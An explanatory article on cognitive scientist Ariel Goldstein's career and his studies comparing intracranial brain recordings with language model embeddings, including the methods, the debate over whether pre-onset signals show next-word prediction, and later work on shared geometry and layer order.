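# Ariel Goldstein: career and research on language models and the human brain

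## Goldstein's career and how his research compares brains with language models

Ariel Goldstein is a cognitive scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He compares electrical recordings from inside the human brain with the internal states of language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. His main thesis is that brains and language models share basic computational principles: both predict the next word before it arrives, both register surprise when a different word comes, and both represent a word through its context. He also holds that the circuits carrying out these computations differ greatly.

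In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) contrast this thesis with the older psycholinguistic approach of explaining language through symbols, such as nouns and verbs, and rules for combining them. A language model starts with no such rules and learns from text alone. GPT-2, the OpenAI model in the study, is a transformer, a type of network that processes many words in parallel, while the brain largely processes them one by one. In the abstract, the researchers describe language models as a biologically feasible framework, but in the discussion they acknowledge that transformers are not biologically feasible. These statements are consistent only if "framework" refers to the shared principles and not to the transformer's design.

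### Career

Goldstein did his doctoral research at the Hebrew University under the psychologist Ran Hassin. The Hassin Lab's page *Ariel Goldstien* lists him as a former PhD student, without dates. According to the page, his goal at the time was to find out what consciousness does by trying to show that high-level thinking can happen without it.

He then joined the Princeton neuroscientist Uri Hasson as a postdoctoral fellow. Hasson's *Curriculum Vitae* dates the fellowship from 2017 to 2022, which suggests that Goldstein had finished his doctorate, or nearly so, by 2017. According to the Hasson Lab's page *People*, Hasson built his career on having people watch films and listen to stories in the scanner, because he thought that tightly controlled experiments stripped away the complexity that the brain evolved to handle. His main tool, inter-subject correlation, measures how similarly different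 brains respond to the same story. It can show that a brain region follows the story, but not what the region computes. Language models offered a possible way to explain that computation, since they can process the same story and produce numbers for every word.

In 2020, Goldstein published two papers that set out a research agenda, written with Hasson and Samuel Nastase, another postdoc in the laboratory. *Keep it real* questioned the priority that cognitive neuroscience gives to experimental control. *Direct fit to nature* argued that both brains and artificial networks learn by fitting large amounts of experience directly, without first finding simple rules behind it. The later experiments seem to put the ideas in these papers into practice.

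Goldstein's appointment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem probably dates from 2022 or soon after. The March 2022 paper lists Princeton and Google Research among its institutions, but not the Hebrew University. Hasson's CV, whose latest entries are from 2023, lists Goldstein as an assistant professor there. The Israeli Research Community Portal's profile *Goldstien Ariel* now lists him as a senior lecturer in both the business school and the Department of Cognitive and Brain Sciences.

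The university often spells his surname "Goldstien", while his papers use "Goldstein". The Hassin Lab's list *Former Lab Members* includes an Alon Goldstein, who studied goals and preferences. A 2020 paper on masked motion, with Hassin as last author, lists two authors as "Goldstein A", so an automatic index could easily merge them.

### The collaboration with Princeton, NYU and Google

The research needs patients with electrodes in their heads, people who can analyse the recordings, and people who can work with large neural networks. The patients come from the Comprehensive Epilepsy Center at NYU Langone, a hospital in New York. Hasson had ties to New York University before Goldstein arrived. He was a postdoc there from 2004 to 2008, and by 2012 he was publishing with Werner Doyle and Orrin Devinsky, two of the NYU doctors who later co-authored Goldstein's papers.

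Google's involvement seems to have grown out of a Google Research fellowship that Hasson held from 2018 to 2021. Schain and Goldstein (2025) reviewed five years of joint studies in *Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations*, a post published on 21 March 2025. The post lists Mariano Schain as a software engineer at Google Research and Goldstein as a visiting researcher, a title Goldstein may or may not still hold. It also credits the DeepCognitionLab, Goldstein's group, which spans his two departments in Jerusalem.

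Google contributed engineering and machine-learning expertise, but the main studies used models from OpenAI (GPT-2 and the speech recogniser Whisper) and Meta (Llama 2). The Hasson laboratory's public repositories contain the code for extracting embeddings and fitting the regressions in the latest of these papers.

*The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) has a clearer division of labour and no Google authors. The NYU team and Bobbi Aubrey of Princeton supplied the recordings and did the first curation. Goldstein was one of four people who designed the methods, and Zaid Zada, a doctoral student of Hasson's, wrote the analysis software.

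### The podcast recordings

Two of Goldstein's central papers, the one from 2022 and one from November 2025, use brain recordings from the same half-hour of listening. The listeners were epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for clinical monitoring. This method, called electrocorticography (ECoG), tracks brain activity over tens of milliseconds, far faster than MRI can, and each electrode records from a small patch of tissue beneath it. Its drawback is that doctors choose the electrode sites to suit the patient, without regard to the research.

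Ten patients heard "Monkey in the Middle", a 30-minute story of 5,113 words from the radio programme *This American Life*. The researchers dropped one patient because of heavy epileptic activity and a poor signal. The remaining nine had 1,339 electrodes between them, 1,106 on the left side of the brain and 233 on the right. The patients listened to the story, then answered questions to show that they had followed it. Nobody asked them to guess words or told them that the researchers would later look for prediction.

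Nine patients is a large group for this method, though small by most other standards. Electrode coverage is also uneven. Each patient has between 75 and 264 electrodes, and one has none on the left. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, argue that the results should hold beyond the group because the patients have no significant language deficits. That may be slightly generous. Zada and colleagues published a patient table with verbal comprehension scores for seven of the nine, which range from 63 to 145 on a scale where the population average is 100.

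In March 2022 the team said it would release the data in six months, after anonymising them. Zada and colleagues announced the full public dataset in a preprint in February 2025, and *Scientific Data* published the final paper later that year. Anyone can now download the recordings from OpenNeuro, a free archive for brain data, along with the audio, a transcript with a time stamp for each word, and tutorials that reproduce the basic analyses. The dataset lists 1,330 electrodes, nine fewer than the earlier papers. It also includes five descriptions of the story, based on the raw sound spectrum, speech sounds, grammar, static word embeddings and GPT-2's contextual embeddings, so that other researchers can compare rival accounts.

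Researchers outside Goldstein's group have also used the data. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2026) uses 1,268 of the electrodes to study models of audio. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026) uses the podcast's stimuli and model features to dispute Goldstein's evidence for prediction.

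### From a word to a correlation

The first step in the analysis was to find when each word began. Software matched the transcript to the audio, and a listener corrected the timings by hand.

Each word then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Static embeddings, such as those from GloVe, give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs, so "shot" has the same embedding whether it means a drink or a photograph. Contextual embeddings change with the preceding words. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers, each of which produces 1,600 numbers per word based on roughly the last thousand words of the story.

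The researchers take a word's contextual embedding from the model's output at the *previous* word, the state the model uses to predict the next word. They chose this because the model has not yet received the word at that point, just as the patients had not heard it before the speaker said it.

Next, the researchers reduced the 1,600 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most and discards the rest. A regression with 1,600 weights would fit a lot of noise if it were trained on fewer than 5,000 words. In the main analysis of the 2025 paper, Goldstein and colleagues ran this step on all the words, including those reserved for testing, which could in principle leak information into the test. They repeated it with only the training words and got the same results.

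The researchers predict the power of an electrode's signal between 70 and 200 hertz, which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. They average this power over a 200-millisecond window and slide the window in 25-millisecond steps from two seconds before the word's onset to two seconds after, which gives 161 positions, or lags. A negative lag refers to brain activity from before the word began.

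For one electrode and one lag, the encoding model is an ordinary linear regression:

ŷᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + … + b₅₀xᵢ₅₀

Here xᵢ₁ to xᵢ₅₀ are the 50 numbers for word *i*, and ŷᵢ is the predicted signal at that lag. The weights b₀ to b₅₀ are those that minimise the squared error on 90 percent of the words. The researchers use them to predict the signal for the other 10 percent, then rotate through ten such splits until every word has had a prediction from a model that never trained on it. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted signal ŷ and the actual signal y across these held-out words:

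r = Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)(yᵢ − mean y) / √[Σ(ŷᵢ − mean ŷ)² × Σ(yᵢ − mean y)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the signal, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship to it.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that for some electrode, 200 milliseconds after word onset, training gave the rule ŷ = 0.1 + 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂. Four held-out words might then look like this:

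| Word (invented data) | x₁ | x₂ | Predicted signal | Actual signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monkey | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ran | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| the | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| cookie | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The model predicts the general order of the responses correctly except for "cookie", where it predicts a strong response but the measured one is weak. The correlation is about 0.52, which could easily be luck with only four words. The real analyses use thousands.

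The researchers repeat this procedure for every electrode and every lag. When they also compare all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, they get 7,728 correlations for each electrode (48 layers × 161 lags). Goldstein and colleagues say the core analysis of their 2025 paper takes about two and a half hours on a shared university cluster.

With so many correlations, some will look strong by chance. To guard against this, the team scrambled the timing of each electrode's signal 5,000 times, which broke its link to the words but kept its natural rhythm, and reran the regressions each time. An electrode counted only if its real peak score stood out from the scrambled ones. The 160 left-hemisphere electrodes that passed were in auditory, motor and language areas. The team used the static GloVe embeddings for this selection, a sensible precaution for the 2025 study because choosing electrodes that match GPT-2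 and then reporting that they match GPT-2 would be circular.

The timing is less precise than the 25-millisecond steps. Goldstein and colleagues calculated in 2022 that their filtering mixes up to 93 milliseconds of later signal into each moment, and the averaging window extends another 100 milliseconds forward. A score at a lag of −100 milliseconds may therefore include some of the brain's response to the word itself, but filtering and averaging could not carry that response back to −500 milliseconds.

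Goldstein and his co-authors describe a high score as "alignment" between brain and model, meaning a statistical match in which a weighted sum of the model's numbers tracks the signal at an electrode better than chance. (In AI safety, the same word refers to whether a system has the goals its makers intend.) Schain and Goldstein point out that the regressions could have found little or no match. But a match does not show that the brain stores a list of 50 numbers, or that it arrives at its activity by the steps GPT-2 uses. Embeddings carry information about many things, including a word's grammar, its meaning and the words around it, and any of these could drive the correlation.

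For that reason, comparing scores is more informative than looking at a single one. If contextual embeddings predict an electrode's activity better than static ones, context probably matters to that activity. Zada and colleagues also recommend measuring how much of the signal each set of features explains that the others cannot. They warn that neighbouring words have similar contextual embeddings, which can raise the scores at lags far from a word's onset.

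## Does the brain predict the next word? The 2022 study and the challenges to it

People read expected words faster than unexpected ones, and the brain responds more strongly to an unexpected word about 400 milliseconds after it begins. Many psychologists take these effects as a sign that people predict upcoming words, but both appear only once the word has arrived, so they may just mean that an odd word is harder to fit into its sentence. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues offered evidence of prediction from brain activity before each word, in people who were simply listening to a story. Prediction before the word is the first of the paper's three shared principles, alongside surprise and context. It was the most original of the three and is the one other researchers now dispute.

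### Guessing the next word of the podcast

The team first measured how well people can predict ordinary speech. They recruited 300 people online, in six groups of 50, and gave each group one part of the podcast transcript. Participants saw up to ten words, typed a guess for the next one, then saw the right answer and moved forward one word. Groups given later parts first listened to the story up to that point. This produced 50 guesses per word for nearly all of the story's 5,113 words.

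On average, 28 percent of the guesses for a word were right, while someone who always answered "the" would have scored 6 percent. For about 600 words, more than 70 percent of people guessed correctly.

Words that were easy for people to predict also tended to be easy for GPT-2. The share of people who guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability that GPT-2 assigned to it. The most popular human guess and GPT-2's top guess were both right for 27.6 percent of the words and both wrong for 54.7 percent. Only the human guess was right for 9.2 percent and only GPT-2's for 8.4 percent, so overall accuracy was about 37 percent for the human guess and 36 percent for GPT-2's. The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-2 received only two preceding tokens, and it rose with more context until it levelled off at 0.79 with about a hundred words.

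These participants were reading, had time to think and knew their task was to guess. The experiment shows that people can predict many words of a natural story, but not that they do so while listening.

### Brain activity before the word begins

For this, the team used electrode recordings from the epilepsy patients. They began with static GloVe embeddings because a contextual embedding also reflects the preceding words, and might match brain activity from before the word only for that reason.

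Averaged over 160 electrodes, the encoding model predicted brain activity better than chance from 800 milliseconds before the word began. (The figure is 800 in the main text but 1,000 in a figure caption.) The score peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after onset. With GPT-2's contextual embeddings, the model did better than chance as early as four seconds before onset. At the podcast's pace, even 800 milliseconds is more than two words, and four seconds is about eleven. Eleven words is much further ahead than anyone could plausibly guess, so much of that early score must come from the context in the embedding.

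The most persuasive result comes from the words GPT-2 failed to predict. The researchers counted a word as correctly predicted if it was among GPT-2's five most probable candidates, as 62 percent of the words were. For the rest, they compared the embedding of the word GPT-2 had wrongly predicted with that of the word the speaker actually said. Brain activity matched the wrong guess better before the word's onset and the actual word better afterwards. Human guesses gave similar results. If the early signal had been only a response to the actual word, spread backwards in time by the filtering, brain activity should have matched the actual word better in both periods.

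### Entropy and surprise

To connect what happens before a word with what happens after it, the team used two quantities from GPT-2's probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the word arrives:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, and p(x) is the probability that GPT-2 gives that token. (Goldstein and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, evidently a slip.) Surprise, which they call cross-entropy, depends only on the word that actually comes:

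S = −log₂ p(actual word)

With base-2 logarithms, both come out in bits. Entropy is the surprise that the model should expect on average.

In the paper's example, a photographer has thrown down some cookies "to try to entice the", and GPT-2 gives the next word, "monkeys", a probability of 0.82. The surprise is −log₂ 0.82, or about 0.29 bits. A word with a probability of 0.01 would have produced 6.6 bits. Entropy also depends on how GPT-2 distributes the remaining 0.18, which the paper does not give. If 18 other words had a probability of 0.01 each, the entropy would be 0.82 × 0.29 + 18 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 1.4 bits. If 20 words were equally likely instead, the entropy would be 4.3 bits.

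In the patients, brain activity before a word's onset was higher when GPT-2 was confident in its prediction (low entropy). After onset, activity rose with surprise, and this relationship peaked at about 400 milliseconds. Since words tend to be more surprising when the model is uncertain, the team calculated each correlation while holding the other quantity constant.

The surprise effect is probably the most reliable of the brain results, because it agrees with decades of earlier work, but it is also the least specific. As *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* points out, responses after a word's onset could reflect the effort of integrating the word into its sentence, and researchers first used surprise as a measure of that kind of difficulty.

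### Context

The brain's response to a word seems to depend on its context, and the evidence for this is strong. Contextual embeddings gave significant scores at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where static embeddings had not. To remove the context, the team averaged GPT-2's embeddings over all the occurrences of a word, so that "monkey" had the same numbers throughout the story. The scores fell to the level of GloVe. They also dropped substantially when the team swapped the embeddings between occurrences of the same word.

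They also ran the analysis in reverse, training a neural network to identify words from brain activity. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the decoder ranks a true instance of a word above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its best, the decoder reached 0.74 with contextual embeddings and 0.68 with static ones (GloVe). It also reached 0.68 with random numbers assigned to each word, so the information about meaning in GloVe did not visibly improve the score.

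The peak of 0.74 came from a window centred 150 milliseconds after onset, when the patients were already hearing the word, so it is evidence for contextual representation, not prediction. The decoder did detect some information about the coming word from about a second before onset, but the same objection applies to that result as to the encoding scores.

### Could the words already heard explain it?

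Neighbouring words are related, so a regression can use a word's embedding to predict brain activity before the word's onset, even if the brain predicts nothing. "Tree" often follows "pine", "goes" follows "he" but not "they", and in a detective story "Holmes" follows "Sherlock". Suppose a listener's brain responds only to words it has already heard. While the listener hears "Sherlock", the brain responds to that word. A regression given the embedding of "Holmes" can still predict this response above chance, because it has learned which words usually come before "Holmes".

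In the simplest case, where the coming word is related to the earlier response only through the previous word, the correlations multiply:

r(coming word, earlier response) = r(coming word, previous word) × r(previous word, earlier response)

If the two correlations on the right were 0.5 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the correlation between the coming word and the earlier response would be 0.1. Scores in this field are often that small.

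Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen the problem and tried several controls in 2022. They subtracted the previous word's contribution from each GloVe embedding. They also replaced GloVe with random numbers, so that the embeddings of related words no longer resembled each other. Since a regression could still learn that one particular word tends to follow another, they removed word pairs that occurred repeatedly in the story. Finally, they compared a model given only the previous word's random numbers with one also given the coming word's, and the second did better before the coming word's onset. Under every control, brain activity could still be predicted before the word began, and they concluded that the brain is constantly predicting.

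In *Stimulus dependencies* (*eLife*), Inés Schönmann and three co-authors tested whether these controls work by running the same analysis on things that cannot predict. They first looked for Goldstein's results in recordings made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In one dataset, three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, about 85,700 words. Embeddings predicted their brain activity before word onset, and did so better for predictable words. In a second dataset, 27 people heard about an hour of computer-generated speech. Embeddings again predicted brain activity before word onset, but no better for predictable words.

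They then replaced the brain recordings with static or random embeddings of the words in one test, and with the sound of the speech in another. They summarised the sound of each word by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. The embedding of the coming word predicted the sound of earlier words, even though a sound recording cannot anticipate anything. In the natural recordings, it did so better when the coming word was predictable. In the computer-generated speech, neither the sound nor the listeners' brain activity showed an effect of predictability. That parallel is suggestive, although the sound measurements for that dataset were poorer because they included the silences between words.

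The same controls failed for sound. After Schönmann and colleagues removed repeated word pairs, random embeddings still predicted earlier sounds. For example, if "the monkey", "a monkey" and "this monkey" each occur once, no pair repeats, but "monkey" still tends to follow a short, quiet word, and a regression can learn that. The researchers also used a more general form of Goldstein's subtraction, removing from each embedding everything that a linear model could predict from the previous one. The cleaned embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds, because a regression can still learn what tends to precede a word as long as the embedding identifies that word.

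All this was also true of the podcast from Goldstein's study. The result seems to me decisive against the 2022 controls, because a test that gives a positive result for a sound recording does not establish that a brain is predicting.

This does not show that the brain's early signal consists only of leftovers. One of the paper's reviewers made this point even after the revision, and Schönmann and colleagues replied that they aimed to establish what should count as evidence, not to settle whether the brain predicts. They note that the podcast's sound was more predictable before onset than the brain activity Goldstein had reported. But brain recordings contain a lot of noise, which lowers correlations, and sound recordings contain almost none. The brain activity could therefore carry more information about the next word than the sound does and still have the lower correlation.

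Their two tests also leave out GPT-2's wrong guesses, the best evidence in the 2022 paper, but the objection probably extends to that evidence too. GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess will often fit those words better than the surprising word that followed, and a regression could recover the earlier words from it more easily. Anyone could use the public data to check whether the podcast's sound before a word's onset also matches the wrong guess better than the actual word.

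A similar problem has turned up outside language. One team concluded from MEG recordings that the brain activates a template of an expected tone before it sounds. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation*, a reanalysis of those recordings, found that the most likely next tone was also close in pitch to the previous one, which was enough to explain the result.

### Does the early signal resemble the later one?

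In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) examined the same question using the Sherlock Holmes recordings and Goldstein's podcast data. Jakub Szewczyk is an author of both this paper and Schönmann's. The team removed the influence of the previous eight words (about two seconds of speech) from each embedding, and then removed the repeated word pairs. The early signal remained almost intact. They take this as evidence that correlations between neighbouring words do not explain the signal, but Schönmann's results suggest that such corrections cannot rule out this explanation.

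Azizpour and colleagues mainly tested whether the early signal resembles the response to the word itself. An ordinary encoding analysis fits a new regression at every lag, so it can succeed before and after word onset using entirely different patterns. They instead trained a regression on activity about 300 milliseconds after onset and tested it on activity before onset. If the brain activates a word early, in the same form it uses when it hears that word, the regression should still work. It worked only in a narrow window just before onset, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal. When the researchers removed everything in the early activity that correlated with the later activity, this overlap disappeared, but most of the early signal remained.

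The early signal is therefore mostly not an early copy of the response to the word. That rules out one form of prediction, but a brain could represent an expected word differently from a heard one, for instance as a rough set of likely meanings. A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* raised this objection, and the authors accepted it for this test. Another reason for caution is that the pattern for a heard word changes quickly after onset, so the brain may have no stable pattern to activate in advance.

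In their reply, the authors put more weight on another analysis. They gave the regression the current word's embedding and then added the next word's. If the brain already represented the next word in any form a linear model could read, the score should have risen before that word began, but it rose only once people heard the word. By contrast, adding the previous word's embedding did improve the score, which suggests that information about a word remains in brain activity after the word ends.

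Goldstein and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 and found that adding the coming word to the previous one did help before onset. Both teams analysed the podcast recordings but got opposite results. The choice of embeddings may partly explain this. Goldstein's team used random numbers, while Azizpour's main analysis used GPT-2's internal state after it had read the current word. That state already contains GPT-2's expectations about the next word, so adding the next word might help little even if the brain does predict. Azizpour's team also got a negative result with static embeddings, which avoid this problem, but that result came from the MEG data.

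The paper is also at an earlier stage than Schönmann's. The April 2026 version is an unrevised preprint, and *eLife*'s editors called the support for its central conclusion incomplete, but Schönmann's evidence convincing. Reviewers asked for significance tests and a longer context than the 50 tokens that GPT-2 received, and the authors promised both.

### What Goldstein's group has conceded, and what would settle the matter

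In their 2025 paper on GPT-2's layers, Goldstein and colleagues write that correlations before word onset may come from prediction or from "residual encoding of prior contextual features", and that the two are hard to separate by timing alone because a contextual embedding contains both the past and expectations about the future. This concession is limited because it applies to contextual embeddings, while the 2022 argument rested mainly on static and random ones. They also do not address the finding that the controls fail on sound. In the paper's introduction, they still describe predictions before word onset as something that researchers have found in the brain.

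Schönmann and colleagues propose that early brain activity should count as evidence of prediction only if it carries more information about the next word than a passive signal such as sound does. This standard is useful but needs care, because a listener can predict only from the story so far and general knowledge. The brain's activity therefore cannot contain more information about the next word than the whole preceding story allows. But the brain can turn that information into an explicit expectation of a particular word, and a good test has to detect this step.

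More podcast recordings will probably not be enough, since in natural speech the expected word and the words before it always go together. An experimenter can vary them separately. Goldstein's 2025 paper suggests deliberately varying how predictable words are, and Schönmann's group also recommends more tightly controlled material. One design would use many passages that share no important words but lead to the same expected word, along with passages that end in identical words but lead to different expected words. Researchers would train a decoder on some passages and test it on others, using only brain activity from before the word, and run the same decoder on the sound.

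If the decoder could identify the expected word from brain activity but not from the sound, even when a different word followed, leftovers from earlier words would be a poor explanation, and Goldstein's first principle would gain the direct support it now lacks. A clear failure would count heavily against the principle, provided the recordings were good enough to identify the same words once people heard them. Azizpour and colleagues describe earlier experiments that come close, in which brain activity just before a highly predictable noun revealed whether it named something animate. But those experiments put a one-second gap before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess deliberately, so a decisive test would have to work at the speed of normal speech.

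## Do brains and language models represent and process words alike?

The 2022 study gave good evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, represents a word according to its context, but it did not show how far the similarity extends. Goldstein's later studies test whether words relate to each other in similar ways in the brain and in the model, whether the similarity holds in ordinary conversation, and whether brain activity after a word follows the order of the model's layers.

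### Words left out of training

Repeated words can make an encoding model look better than it is. If "monkey" occurs in both the training and test data, the regression can do well on it by learning only how the brain responds to that word. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* by keeping one randomly chosen occurrence of each of 1,100 different words from the podcast. They split these into ten blocks of 110, trained on nine blocks and tested on the tenth, so no test word appeared in the training data.

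The recordings came from the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG), which contains Broca's area and is central to language. Three patients had unusually dense grids there, with 81 electrodes in total. Each word therefore had 81 activity values, which the researchers call its "brain embedding". They predicted these values from GPT-2's contextual embedding of the word, reduced to 50 numbers as before.

The regression is a linear map, ŷ = Wx + b, where x is a word's GPT-2 embedding and ŷ is its predicted brain embedding. If a new word lies halfway between two others in GPT-2's space, its predicted brain embedding lies halfway between theirs. So after training on words such as "law" and "judge", the map places "court" in the brain's space using only its position relative to them in GPT-2's space. If the brain arranged words in an unrelated way, the map's predictions would be no better than chance.

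It worked in all three patients, best at about 200 milliseconds after word onset. When the team shuffled the embeddings among the test words, the score fell to about zero, and in the precentral gyrus, a neighbouring strip that controls movement, they found no significant match. They also ran the test in reverse, using brain activity to pick out the right word from the 110 in a test block. The AUC peaked at 0.60, 0.65 and 0.67 in the three patients and 0.70 with their electrodes pooled. (Encoding was also significant up to 700 milliseconds before onset, but Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, points out that the statistical structure of language may produce such results.)

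A map could still succeed by treating a test word, such as "monkey", as if it were a similar training word, such as "baboon". To check, the researchers replaced each test word's embedding with that of the most similar training word. The predictions got significantly worse, so the match depends on finer differences between words. With static GloVe embeddings, the swap made no significant difference, except in a more lenient version of the test. The drop with contextual embeddings could also reflect the preceding words, because these embeddings carry traces of them that a similar word from another part of the story would not share. The team says it controlled for this with substitute embeddings that joined the GloVe embeddings of the ten previous words.

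The term "shared geometry" slightly overstates the result. A linear map can stretch some directions and flatten others, so two words may be close together in GPT-2 and much further apart in the brain. Goldstein and his co-authors acknowledge that the two geometries are similar but not identical, and they recommend repeating the study with more patients.

They also did not measure how much of GPT-2's space the brain shares. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured this for several models, using the podcast recordings and two other datasets. They searched for the smallest set of directions in a model's embeddings that predicts brain activity as well as the whole embedding does. That set had 1 to 3 percent as many directions as the embedding has dimensions, or about 20 on average for the podcast. Directions learned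 from some listeners also predicted brain activity in a listener left out of the training data, so they are not specific to individual brains.

This suggests that the overlap is real but limited to a few directions. There may be more than 20, since noisy recordings from a limited number of electrodes can reveal only the strongest ones. Paris and Finn also found that the brain-related directions are not the ones along which the embeddings vary most. Goldstein usually keeps only the 50 directions with the most variation, which probably discards some useful information and makes his scores too low.

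### A hundred hours of conversation

The patients in the podcast study only listened, and they all heard the same story. For *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025), Goldstein and his collaborators recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock as they talked with family, friends and hospital staff about whatever they chose. The recordings, from 644 usable electrodes, cover about 50 hours of listening (289,971 words) and 50 hours of speaking (230,238 words).

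The team used the speech recogniser Whisper because it handles both sound and words. Its encoder turns sound into "speech embeddings", which its decoder uses to produce text, forming "language embeddings" in the process. They fitted encoding models for both kinds of embedding and tested them on conversations left out of training.

When patients listened, speech embeddings best predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus (STG), a region on the side of the brain that processes speech sounds, an average of 54 milliseconds after word onset. Language embeddings best predicted activity in the IFG later, at 247 milliseconds. When patients spoke, the order reversed. Prediction peaked first in the IFG, about 505 milliseconds before the word began, and then in the areas that control and sense movement, about 200 milliseconds before it. Prediction in the STG peaked about 200 milliseconds after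 the word began, apparently because speakers were hearing their own voices.

This order is expected, since people decide what to say, prepare to say it, then hear it. Finding it in unscripted talk is a good sign that the method works. The exact gaps are less informative because the researchers timed the IFG with language embeddings and the other regions with speech embeddings, so part of each gap may come from the embeddings rather than the regions. Peak times also varied by about 200 milliseconds between electrodes.

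Speech embeddings were better at predicting activity in the STG and language embeddings in the IFG, but each also predicted activity in the other region. Schain and Goldstein call this a "soft hierarchy". When the team gave Whisper's decoder the sound as well as the transcript, its language embeddings predicted IFG activity better, which suggests that even this language area keeps some information about how words sound.

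### Layers and milliseconds

GPT-2 XL passes each word through 48 layers in sequence. In their 2025 paper on those layers, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether the brain goes through a similar sequence over time. For each layer, they found the lag at which its embeddings best predicted a region's activity in the podcast recordings. They then correlated layer number with lag. A correlation near 1 means deeper layers match later activity.

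| Region | Electrodes | Words GPT-2 predicted | Words GPT-2 did not predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle STG | 28 | No clear order | −0.10 |
| Anterior STG | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| IFG | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The "predicted" words are the 1,709 that GPT-2 ranked first, and the others are the 1,808 that were not among its top five. In the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, the first layer matched activity about 100 milliseconds before word onset, and the last layer matched activity about 400 milliseconds after it. The middle superior temporal gyrus (STG) is close to the primary auditory areas and mainly handles sound, which may be why its activity did not follow the order of the layers.

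In the IFG, the order held for both predicted and unpredicted words. In the anterior STG, it disappeared for unpredicted words, although the paper says the results held for both. Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so the 48 layers are not independent observations, and the paper's tiny p-values (below 10⁻¹² in the IFG) exaggerate the certainty. But the effect survived an analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients, and it appeared again with the 32 layers of Llama 2.

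The order could also have a more mundane explanation. Because each embedding comes from GPT-2's output at the previous word, the first layer mostly reflects that word and the last layer reflects GPT-2's prediction of the next word. The brain also moves from one word to the next. If the middle layers were just mixtures of the two words, they would fall into the right order even if they did nothing brain-like.

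To test this, the team made fake layers by mixing the first and last layers in different proportions:

fake layer = (1 − a) × first layer + a × last layer

where a runs from 0 to 1. They drew 46 of these mixtures at random, sorted them, placed them between the real first and last layers and recalculated the correlation between layer and lag. They repeated this 10,000 times. The real layers gave significantly higher correlations (p < 0.01), so the order depends on something GPT-2 computes in between. The control rules out a straight-line mixture, though not every gradual change from one word to the next.

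### How strong is the match?

The layer correlations of around 0.9 describe the order of the peaks, not how well the models predict brain activity. At the best electrodes in the conversation recordings, speech embeddings had correlations of up to 0.50 with the signal, and language embeddings about 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that speech embeddings accounted for up to 25 percent of the variation in the signal and language embeddings for about 6 percent. These figures understate the match because some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict, but they still leave plenty of room for differences between brain and model.

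Across models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), the fit to the podcast recordings improved with the logarithm of model size and levelled off at around 7 billion. Size also changed which layers fitted best. In a model with 125 million parameters, early layers best fitted the STG and later ones the IFG. In a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family, layers in the first quarter of the network best fitted most electrodes, and the regional order was visible only within the first half. Any correspondence between a model's layers and the brain's hierarchy therefore depends partly on which model is used.

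The geometry study, the layer study, these results on model size and the 2022 paper all use responses to the same half-hour podcast. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate replications would be, because a peculiarity of that story could affect them all. The conversation study is a better check because it used entirely different speech. Its encoding results were similar with GPT-2 and Whisper's decoder, but it did not repeat the geometry test or the analysis of GPT-2's layers.

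### Same features or same mechanism?

The conversation paper offers two readings of the match between language model embeddings and brain activity. The weaker reading is that the regression translates between two different codes, and language models are useful tools for predicting brain activity. The stronger is that brains and models share computational principles. Goldstein and his co-authors give two arguments for the stronger reading. The first is that a simple linear map is enough to predict brain activity from the embeddings, and the second is that the embeddings predict it much better than symbolic features do.

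Another explanation, from Antonello and Huth's *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), is that embeddings predict brain activity because language models capture a wide variety of linguistic features and brains respond to many of the same ones. This would hold even if models and brains have different objectives. Antonello and Huth found that how well a representation predicts future words is neither the only nor the best explanation of how well it matches the brain. Within a single model, the representations that best predicted future words matched the brain less well than others did.

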